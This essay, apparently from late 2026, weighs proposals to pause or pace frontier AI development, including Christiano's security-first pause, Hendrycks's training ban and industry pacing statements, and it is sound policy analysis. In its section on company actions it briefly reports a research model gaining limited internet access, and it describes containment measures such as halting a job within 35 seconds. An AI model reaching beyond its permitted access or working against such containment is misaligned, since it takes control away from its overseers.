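A shortage of chips is a serious obstacle for someone who steals only methods, but a much smaller one for someone who steals weights, because they can skip the training run. If an American company had enough chips to run a million AI researchers, a thief with 7% as many chips could run 70,000, far more than the number of human researchers at any AI company. So although methods are easier to steal than weights, they are currently harder for China to exploit.

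That reassurance might not last, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A method that got the same result with a tenth of the computing power would cut the 43 months to a little over four. If automated research improves algorithms as quickly as Christiano expects, stolen methods would most help the developers with the fewest chips.

The other way to keep rivals from catching up is to get them to slow down too. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty on superintelligence. In October, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. This is in some tension with Christiano's proposal,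 because better security would make an American lead last longer, which would help America slow down alone but might make China more reluctant to sign. However, a treaty would achieve little if either side could still steal the other's best model.

There is little sign yet that Chinese companies would join a pause. President Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, that they had agreed to some "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting gives little more detail. The post also reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

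### Would enforcing it take a surveillance state?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants a broader and longer pause than Christiano does. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he would exempt narrow models such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could still sell access to their existing models while they made them more reliable, closed loopholes in their safeguards and helped to patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so the world now needs "a more blunt intervention". He thought the midterm elections had given politicians room to discuss one.

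Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, answered that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak is probably wrong about the largest training runs, at least for now. They need enormous data centres full of specialised chips. There are a few dozen of these, and inspecting them would intrude only on their owners. But better algorithms would let people do the same training with fewer chips each year, so inspectors would have to visit ever smaller sites, and under an indefinite ban Hodak could eventually be right.

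That is one reason to pause algorithm research as well. *We're Not Ready* raised a related worry, that governments might ban large training runs while researchers kept improving algorithms and manufacturers kept adding hardware. When the ban ended, developers would combine the two and progress would jump. Hendrycks's pause has this problem unless it also covers algorithm research. If companies keep buying chips during Christiano's pause, the first training run after it could be very large.

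But algorithm research is much harder to police than training. Someone can have an important idea anywhere and test it on a small cluster. A law against that would require monitoring what thousands of people think about at work. Christiano avoids the need for such a law by asking companies to stop voluntarily, but each company would still want to know that its competitors had stopped. The best precedent for checking this is probably METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A few such inspectors at each company could notice if a research team was still working on algorithms or if the company's models were improving suspiciously fast. They would be much less likely to catch a researcher working alone with a notebook, but that person is not going to cause an intelligence explosion.

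### Other plans for slowing down

The best-supported alternative is to prepare to control the pace of AI development, without stopping anything yet. In July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark printed it in full in *Import AI 467* and listed among the signatories the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Clark called slowing down a collective action problem, since every company and country is under pressure not to do it alone.

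In August, Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quoted several people on how pacing differs from pausing. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can switch the engine off. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the statement, said most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

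Christiano's plan and the statement both aim to make it possible to slow down later. The signatories list security among the things that extra time would allow. Christiano puts security first because the other tools won't work without it. Even if a government built a perfect system for making American companies slow down together, someone else could still be running a stolen copy of their latest model.

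| Plan | What would stop | For how long | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | research on better training algorithms | until security is good enough, possibly 6–12 months | OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably others |
| Hendrycks | the biggest training runs, with exemptions for narrow models | indefinitely | governments |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | nothing yet | – | the US government, with other countries |
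| Irving | research that makes leading models more capable | while researchers work out which safety methods to trust | one company at first, or fewer than ten leaders together |
| Alexander's Plan C | the last step to superintelligence | as long as the lead lasts | the leading safety-minded companies |

Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of AISI and has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is more hopeful than most about coordination. He thinks fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed to: the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. Christiano spoke of everyone at two companies, which is thousands of people. Irving's number is more useful, because staff who disagreed with a pause could hardly continue the research without their employer's computers. But the people Irving has in mind answer to investors, boards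 and voters, and they may not be willing to slow down. Irving says that none of the companies' heads want to hear the argument for stopping alone.

Irving made that argument anyway in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. He denied that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does. He argued that the danger had grown so great that even a company acting alone would do better to stop, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz didn't agree with him then, though he was "a lot less confident" about it than two weeks before.

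The theft argument adds a point to Irving's: a company that can't keep its discoveries from being stolen gains less from making them, so it gives up less by pausing. But this gives a company with excellent security no reason to pause, and it would even be a reason to hurry once a company had secured its systems.

Scott Alexander (2026) would rather AI companies paused later. In *Against SURA*, posted on 31 October, before the lectures, he hoped for a global pause but wanted a fallback he called Plan C. The leading safety-minded companies would stay ahead of the others, pause together on the brink of superintelligence, and use up their lead on alignment research, with help from very advanced AI. They would release their system just before their rivals caught up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* on 28 November that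 this was functionally the same as the plan of people who simply want America to race ahead and win. He claimed only medium confidence in any of his views on the subject.

Theft would hurt Plan C more than any other plan, because Plan C depends on having a lead of two or six months at the most dangerous moment, when the companies' models would be more worth stealing than ever. Alexander's readers might therefore have more reason than anyone to want Christiano's pause, provided it didn't use up the whole lead.

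### What the companies have done

AI companies have been much more willing to call for a slowdown than to start one. In July, Altman and other leaders said they supported pacing AI development (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for slowing AI research (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*). Altman then told employees that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies might find it hard to agree. On 12 September, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also urged caution and that OpenAI would delay going public.

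Any such agreement might run into antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing not to improve their products. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quoted in August, suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they cooperate with government approval. They could then share security practices and coordinate delays. Hammond put off the question of China because he thought the American companies had to solve their own problem first.

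On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The two pauses, which lasted less than four weeks altogether, show that a leading company can halt its most valuable work without collapsing. Christiano is asking for a pause several times as long, and he wants it to start before an accident.

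OpenAI can also restart quickly. Mowshowitz wrote in August that the company had invoked its own "critical" risk threshold for its model Astra and locked it down. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Altman that month that OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" at that threshold until it had strong safeguards. By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was on sale, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

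In November, OpenAI described its later rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

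Most of this is designed to contain models, while Christiano's proposal is meant to prevent theft. The two overlap a little, because cutting off the internet removes one way to extract a model's weights. But Hacktron got in through employees' accounts, and the intruders Christiano described were on Slack and in shared code. A halt within 35 seconds is a brake in his sense, as long as nobody else has a copy of the model.

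Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have answered his proposal in public. In December, though, they did something similar on a smaller scale when the Trump administration asked the leading companies to pause research on breaking encryption, where their models were making much faster progress than expected. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused this research. It also quoted an Axios report that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

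That is Christiano's argument applied to a single field, and three competitors accepted it within days. They gave up little by doing so, because they don't make their money by breaking codes, whereas they rely on better training methods to stay ahead of one another. They had also received a request from the government, and nobody has made such a request about algorithm research.
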